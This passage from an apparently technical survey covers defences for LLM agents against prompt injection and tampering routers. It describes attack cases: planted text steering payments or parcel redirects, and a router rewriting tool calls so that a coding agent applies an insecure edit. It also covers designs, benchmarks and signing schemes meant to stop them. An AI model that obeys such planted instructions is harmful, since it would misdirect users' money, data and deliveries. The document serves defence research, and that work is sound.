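Developers can use parts of this approach without building a full labelling system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, each of which gives up some of the agent's flexibility so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
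|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any response to what an action returns |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Steps whose need becomes clear later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Free-text findings from the documents |
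| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only as unread variables | Decisions based on the text itself |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Any branch the program's author did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once it has produced a query or action | Details of the request that a later answer might need |

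The last pattern deals with malicious users. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software then removes the customer's words so that those words cannot influence the quote.

The retailer could use map-reduce for its overnight queue. A model with no tools would sort each ticket into a fixed category, such as "address change" or "refund", and ordinary software would do the rest. An attacker could then get their own ticket into the wrong category but could not affect anyone else's.

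### What planted text can still change

These designs stop untrusted text from choosing the actions, but that text can still falsify a value that a permitted action uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads a user's calendar and emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another email, but can rewrite the schedule at will. In the project example, the supplier could falsify the summary the manager receives.

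A falsified value can also contain a secret. If a program gives the quarantined model both a customer's ticket and an internal file, planted text could make the model copy the file into its answer. The program would then email the file's contents to the customer, even though every tool call was planned. Preventing this requires the confidentiality label, which would show that the customer may not read the file.

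In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses a proof-checking program to establish what such agents guarantee. He compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. An assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone requesting a meeting can therefore count as secure, even if a planted instruction triggers the reply, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

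Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if its monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted data, and never restores them. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Withdrawing the tools even slightly later gives a planted instruction time to work. The rule would be too strict for the retailer's records agent, which needs its editing tool after someone has read the ticket. The proof covers only leaks, so it does not apply to the parcel attack, which changes a row without revealing anything.

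### When the task depends on what the agent reads

The most serious objection to separating data from decisions is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user says "do what Alice asked in her email," the agent has to take its instructions from the email. It can't do the task if it treats the email purely as data, but if it follows the email, it may also follow instructions added by an attacker. A filter can't solve this by examining the text alone, because the same sentence can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another.

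*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause asserted authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The objection is weaker when only a value is missing. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, CaMeL can write a program that extracts the amount and account from the bill and pays it. The bill cannot add a second payment, but a poisoned bill can still supply the wrong account. A policy that refuses account numbers from untrusted sources would prevent that, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill unless the payee's account was already on record.

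Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 could not handle such context-dependent tasks without human help. They put CaMeL in this group and FIDES among the seven exceptions. Their benchmark, AgentPI, covers five ways in which a task can depend on data, each with a matching attack:

- The agent selects a tool, and planted text steers it to a different one.
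- It copies a value into a tool call, and the text supplies a false value.
- It follows an if-then rule, and the text fakes the condition.
- It calculates or compares, and the text distorts the reasoning.
- It follows a document's instructions, and the text adds a harmful one.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. The policy system Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched tools or added instructions. But with Progent in place, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack, although Progent had barely affected the completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. None of the defences did well against false values, faked conditions or distorted reasoning, because the resulting tool calls looked legitimate.

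### ARGUS: checking the evidence for an action

ARGUS, from Weng and colleagues, lets outside data influence an action but checks whether legitimate evidence supports it. Suppose the electricity bill contains a planted note that the same amount must also go to another account as a service charge, "per compliance policy". ARGUS would handle it as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any data, a model turns the user's request into limits on the task.
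2. As the agent works, ARGUS builds a graph that links each text to the action that retrieved it. A model divides each text into passages and labels a passage anomalous if it conflicts with the task or earlier evidence doesn't support it. The note is anomalous because the agent never retrieved any compliance policy.
3. Before an action that changes something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages behind it. The second payment depends on the anomalous note.
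4. A model checks whether the remaining passages would justify the action by themselves, and whether the action stays within the limits from step 1. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

To test ARGUS, the researchers built AgentLure, which has 40 tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. They attacked each task in eight ways, making 320 attacks in total, each written to fit the surrounding material. The table compares ARGUS with no defence and with MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that still occur.

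| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

With ARGUS, the agent completed only two fewer of the 40 tasks when there was no attack, and used 24% more tokens. But most attacked tasks still failed, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would often have succeeded.

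The models that ARGUS uses to label passages and judge evidence read the attacker's text, unlike CaMeL's interpreter, so ARGUS is partly an in-band defence and cannot offer the same guarantee. The attack success rate rose to 5.9% when people who knew ARGUS's full design rewrote the attacks. They rewrote each attack only once, so a more persistent attacker might do better. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini. Neither this study nor AgentPI tested CaMeL or FIDES, so their results don't show how the approaches compare on the same tasks.

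ARGUS also cannot detect a source that is false from the start. In one adaptive attack, the attacker forged the whole invoice, so the only available evidence pointed to the attacker's account. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks against other documents.

### Labels that leave the company

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee holds only if every agent runs through an interpreter that preserves labels and keeps tool results out of instructions. The retailer can install one for each of its own agents but not for a delivery company's. If the retailer sends a customer's address with a label listing who may read it, the delivery company's software may ignore the label or have no matching list of users. The retailer therefore has to decide, before sending the address, whether the delivery company itself may read it.

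Labels on incoming data are equally hard to rely on. The delivery company may mark a reply as trusted because its own agent wrote it, even if the agent drew on a web page or a driver's notes. Even a signed label can be wrong if the agent was hijacked. Under adaptive attack, messages between agents were also the weak point of ARGUS, even though those agents all belonged to one system. The success rate for planted handoff messages rose from 2.5% to 15%.

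Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that data should never become more trusted just by passing from one agent to another. Under this rule, the retailer treats everything the delivery company returns as untrusted, however it is labeled. The retailer can still ask the company's agent narrow questions. If the retailer's software accepts only "deliverable" or "not deliverable" as a reply, text planted at the delivery company can make the answer wrong but cannot reach the retailer's models.

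## Proving where messages and model responses came from

Even a one-word reply such as "deliverable" is useful to the retailer only if the delivery company sent it. A digital signature can show which key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. Providers could also sign model responses, which would let a customer detect a router that rewrites tool calls. But a signature cannot show that a message is true, or that no attacker influenced the agent that wrote it.

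### What a signed message contains

Suppose the retailer gives each agent its own secret key and gives the other agents the matching public key. The software around the model keeps the secret key out of the model's context, so the model cannot leak it. When the triage agent finishes a summary, its software puts the summary's hash and some other details into a record *m*. It then computes a signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *sk* is the triage agent's secret key. The orchestrator's software verifies *σ* with the triage agent's public key and checks that the hash in *m* matches the summary it received. It passes the summary to its model only if both checks succeed.

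If the record held only the hash, someone could copy a genuine message into another job. More fields prevent this:

| Signed field | In the triage agent's message | What the receiver can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Triage agent | A forgery by someone without the triage agent's key |
| Recipient | Orchestrator | A genuine message meant for another agent |
| Task | Tonight's queue | A replay of a message from an earlier task |
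| Time and one-time number | 02:14, plus a random number | A second copy of the same message |
| Content hash | Hash of the summary | An altered summary |
| Earlier contributors | The ticket's number | A message from a source that the receiver's rules exclude |

In the scheme Paul and Nandy tested, each message identifies its sender, task and earlier contributors, and receiving agents quarantine anything unsigned. Signing added 3 milliseconds per message. To stop replays, a receiver also has to store the one-time numbers it has accepted, at least until the messages that carried them expire.

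Each agent can also include the previous agent's signed record in its own. An agent far down the chain could then check who originally requested a job. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A does not allow this.

### A hijacked agent has a valid key

In the parcel attack, the triage agent's software would sign the tainted summary like any other. Every field in the record would be correct, because the triage agent did write the summary for this task from this ticket. The orchestrator's check would therefore succeed, and the victim's parcel would still go to the attacker.

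Paul and Nandy report that signing alone cut injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They attribute this to attackers being unable to forge a valid signature for injected instructions. But their attacker controls only the content that agents read, so a genuine agent signs the tainted answer with its own valid key. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature, which makes the reported drop hard to explain.

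The 2.8% average success rate with signing also looks doubtful. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, in which long messages crowd out the receiver's instructions, succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one unchanged, the average would be 28 / 4 = 7%.

The researchers may have inserted malicious messages without using an agent's key. Receivers would then have quarantined those messages as unsigned, and the 2.8% would measure protection against forgery. If hijacked agents signed the messages, the receivers must have checked more than the signature. For instance, they could have refused requests that traced back to an outside document or that the sender had no right to make. The paper describes only the quarantine of unsigned messages, so its figure is weak evidence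 that signing protects against a hijacked agent.

Refusing every request that traces back to a ticket would also block legitimate address changes. The retailer could instead take the ticket number from the signed list of contributors and use it for the account check described earlier, as long as the triage agent's software, not its model, fills in that number.

Signatures between agents also come too late to catch a dishonest router. If the router changes the triage model's summary, the triage agent's software receives the changed version and signs it.

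### Signing what the model produced

To detect a router's changes, the customer needs a signature made before the response reaches the router. Checking the agent's work afterwards is not enough, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewriting the Response Path*. They had a router alter one edit in bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. In one case, the router replaced a function that makes untrusted text safe to display with one that skips this step. Claude Code applied the edit, and all the tests passed. The altered fixes failed a hidden security check 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the router changed nothing.

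A signature over every byte of the response would catch such edits, but it would also reject honest traffic, since routers often reorder fields or change spacing. Luo and colleagues' design, sign-c, therefore covers only what the agent acts on:

1. The provider's software extracts the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, and writes them in a fixed format, *κ*(*c*). Reordering the fields leaves *κ*(*c*) the same, but changing an argument alters it.
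2. It signs the record *b* = (*s*, *t*, H(*κ*(*q*)), H(*κ*(*c*))), where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and H a hash function.
3. A small program on the customer's machine recomputes *b* from what it sent and received. It hands the tool call to the agent only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old tool call. The router could still delete the signature, so the customer's program must know in advance that the provider signs its responses and which public key it uses. This information can come from the provider's web domain or be included with the program when the customer installs it.

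In replays, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding responses. It accepted all 694 unaltered responses in a separate AgentDojo test. Luo and colleagues ran the signing software themselves, on a widely used open-source router, because no provider offered it. They did not test streams that a router had reassembled or responses it had translated into another provider's format.

The signature does not cover ordinary prose, which is a serious gap for the retailer because the triage agent's summary is prose. A router could change the address in that summary. The orchestrator's model would then produce a tool call with the wrong address, and the provider would sign it. The design's optional encryption of the whole message body should catch the changed address, since it also detects alterations.

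### Receipts for a whole response

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole response, including the prose, together with the customer's request. The signer is normally the provider, though it can be a gateway that the customer trusts. A router sometimes has good reason to change a message, for example to add a default setting or remove personal data from an answer. The router then signs a receipt that links the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. The customer can follow these receipts from the provider's response to the delivered one and see who made each change. The receipts don't show whether a change was reasonable.

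AEX protects streamed answers with a chain of hashes. Let *r* be the hash of the customer's request and *e* the hash of the request after any permitted changes. If *Cᵢ* is the *i*th piece of the answer, then

*h*₀ = H(*r*, *e*) and *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, H(*i*, *Cᵢ*)).

The provider signs the last hash. Dropping, reordering or editing a piece changes every later hash, so the final signature no longer matches. The provider can also sign intermediate hashes, which lets an agent verify the beginning of an answer before the rest arrives. If a router rewrites the stream, these intermediate signatures are useless and the agent must wait for the end.

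Neither of these designs helps much until providers take part. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) avoids this dependence by having the router sign. The signing software runs in a trusted execution environment, where the router's operator cannot alter it. With each request, the customer sends a contract that lists the permitted providers, models and prices. It can also state when the router may switch models, such as only after the first one times out.

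The software enforces this contract and then signs a record of every attempt, the provider's token counts and a hash of the answer. The record also gives the expected charge,

[*p*₁(*n*₁ − *n*₂) + *p*₂*n*₂ + *p*₃*n*₃] / 10⁶,

where *n*₁ is the number of input tokens, *n*₂ the number of those that came from a cache, and *n*₃ the number of output tokens. The prices *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are per million uncached, cached and output tokens. A router's operator could not inflate the token counts without the customer noticing, but the provider still could. The provider could also run a cheaper model than the one the router requested.

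| | Luo and colleagues | Guan | Wang and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Request, tool calls and stop reason | Request and whole response | Request, whole response, route, token counts and charge |
| Streamed answers | Checks completed tool calls | Signed checkpoints, or one signature at the end | Authenticates each piece on arrival and signs a record at the end |
| Legitimate rewriting | Tolerates reformatting that leaves tool calls unchanged | Requires a signed receipt for each change | Sealed software converts requests and responses itself |
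| Added time | 2.97 ms per call (median) | 0.5–1.5 ms to verify (medians) | 0.44 ms per request (95th percentile) |
| Who must adopt it | Provider and customer | Provider or trusted gateway, any router that rewrites, and customer | Router operator and customer |

The times are not directly comparable because Luo and colleagues measured real model calls, Guan used a simulated provider, and Wang and Tian took their main measurements on a single computer outside the trusted environment. All the times are small beside a model call that takes a second or more, so the added time is unlikely to prevent adoption. However, Wang and Tian's router handled 79% as many requests per second at its peak as an unprotected one.

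Receipts can also leak information, because someone who sees the hash of a request can guess the request, hash the guess, and check whether the hashes match. Guan recommends including a random number from the customer in the hash, which makes guessing impractical for anyone who does not know the number.

### A router that cannot read its traffic

Signed responses reveal a router's changes but do not necessarily stop its operator from reading the traffic. AEGIS, the design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, prevents both by moving the part of the router that handles unencrypted text into a trusted execution environment. It works as follows:

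1. The operator publishes the source code for the sealed part. The customer reviews and compiles it, which gives the hash that the genuine program should have.
2. At the start of a session, a program on the customer's machine sends a random number to the router. The hardware returns a signed attestation containing that number, the running program's hash and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
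3. If everything matches, the customer's program sends the request. Otherwise, it sends nothing.
4. The sealed program forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a list fixed in its code, and returns the answer unchanged.

The customer has to check the attestation before sending anything, because a dishonest router could copy a password from the first request. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation. The hash of the certificate ties the attestation to this connection, so the operator cannot show a genuine attestation from one machine while decrypting the traffic on another.

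The operator still manages accounts, chooses among the permitted providers and counts tokens for billing. In the paper's tests, an ordinary router could rewrite tool calls, substitute packages, conceal its tampering by acting only on a trigger, and copy secrets. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. All 300 requests sent through it to three real providers succeeded.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7, so the sealed environment and its checks accounted for about 2. Large requests took longer because the router has to encrypt every byte and move it across the boundary. The delay was 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request, which might contain images.

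The protection depends on someone reviewing the code, so the researchers kept the sealed part to 851 lines to make that practical. They planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A customer can skip the review and accept any version the operator has signed, but LiteLLM's malicious October release also had a valid signature.

### What attestation leaves unproved

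Attestation identifies the program that is running but does not show that the program is harmless. It also gives no information about the provider on the other side of the router or the text passing through. AEGIS would deliver the attacker's ticket unchanged to the model, and the resulting tool call unchanged to the records agent, so it would not stop the parcel attack.

The router's operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer. It is better placed than an outsider to reconstruct text from these patterns because it sees every connection and can collect its own training examples. The sealed program could pad the pieces to hide their sizes, but the AEGIS prototype does not.

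The hardware can fail. Its evidence can be trusted only if the keys that sign it stay secret, and in 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted such keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. An attacker with an attestation key can produce valid-looking evidence for a program running outside an enclave. Researchers also showed in 2015 that a hostile operating system could infer an enclave's secrets from the order in which the enclave accessed its memory.

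AEGIS and the prototype by Wang and Tian run on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a different technology, so these results do not directly apply to them. But both papers exclude physical attacks and leaks through the processor from their guarantees. Customers of either system would also have to trust Amazon, which designs the hardware, signs the attestations and runs the data centres.

### Sealing the model as well

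A sealed router hides requests from its operator, but the provider still reads them. Confidential model serving puts the model and the software that runs it inside trusted hardware too. The customer checks the attestation before sending a prompt, and the company hosting the model should then be unable to read the prompt.

A customer who wants this is limited to the models that such hosts offer. The code is also harder to review, because the enclave contains a whole serving system instead of a small relay. Even an open-source router that chooses providers and handles payments inside its enclave had about eight times as much code as AEGIS, counted the same way.

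Designs such as AFTUNE, which use trusted hardware only to recheck samples of a model's work, do not hide the prompt from the provider.

Attesting the server does not by itself tie a given answer to its request. Phala, a company that sells access to models in trusted hardware, signs hashes of the request and the answer and supplies a receipt that the customer can check against the server's attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove which model answered, without special hardware, but they still add a lot of overhead. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

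### Signed descriptions of agents

In A2A, the delivery company can choose to sign its Agent Card, the file that describes its agent and how to reach it. Before using the card, the retailer's software would check the signature with the delivery company's public key, obtained from a source it trusts, such as the company's web domain. If someone had changed the address in a copied card to divert the retailer's tasks, the check would fail.

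A rogue company can still claim skills its agent lacks, because the signature does not prove that the description is true. An attacker can also register a domain that resembles the delivery company's and sign a card with a key published there. The retailer therefore needs its own list of approved companies and keys, and should give each agent only the data its task requires.

Websites also need to verify the agents that visit them. ChatGPT's agent signs its web requests, and the ticket seller SeatGeek checks those signatures to distinguish the agent from impostors. Each signature includes a time, so the site can reject an old request that someone has copied. Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* explains that OpenAI publishes the public key at a fixed address on ChatGPT's domain. *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes standard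 ways to distribute such keys. A valid signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but a web page could still have hijacked the agent before it sent the request.

### Public logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A signer can still sign two different versions and show each to a different customer. A dishonest router operator could publish a clean program for reviewers and give one targeted customer the hash of a different one. Transparency logs make this harder. A transparency log is a public, append-only list, and anyone can check that its operator has not removed or changed an old entry.

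As in Liu's protocol for checking hosted models, the log's operator combines the entries' hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs it. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the signed hash. For *n* entries this takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a log with a million entries. A second proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

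AEGIS requires both proofs before a customer's program will accept a new version of the router. In the researchers' tests, it refused a version missing from the log and a log rolled back to an earlier state. The log's operator could still show different customers different lists. No customer could detect this alone, so independent observers have to compare the signed hashes they receive.

The client-side log that Liu and colleagues tested has a different purpose, and cannot show whether the recorded responses match what the provider sent.

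The retailer and the delivery company could also log the hashes of their agents' messages. In a dispute, either could then reveal a message and prove that its hash was logged by a certain date, without having published any customer's address. This would help with the problem that each company keeps its own records. But a company could leave a message out, and the log wouldn't show whether an agent had been hijacked when it sent a message.

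### Whether providers sign their responses

No major provider appears to sign its model responses in a form that customers can verify. Luo and colleagues found no such signatures in May 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) stated that users still could not check whether a routing service had substituted another model or an attacker had tampered with the answer. In *Feature request*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked for signed responses or official verification links.

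The technology to sign model responses already exists. In *sign your outputs*, meawoppl (2026) points out that the large providers already authenticate every request and could sign the responses with standard methods. OpenAI already signs its agent's web requests. Anthropic attaches signatures to the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning, but these seem to be meant for its own servers to check when a customer sends a block back. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes failures in January after customers sent blocks from one cloud platform to another.

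Some smaller hosts, including Phala and EigenLabs, do sign responses. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the company signs the model's name, the prompt and the output in every response from its EigenAI service. The documented method joins these parts without separators, so someone could move the last words of the prompt to the start of the output without invalidating the signature. The customer who wrote the prompt would notice, but an auditor who saw only the receipt might not.

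The retailer cannot add a provider's signature itself. For now, it can connect directly to the provider, choose a router whose operator offers attestation, or rely on its own checks of each tool call.
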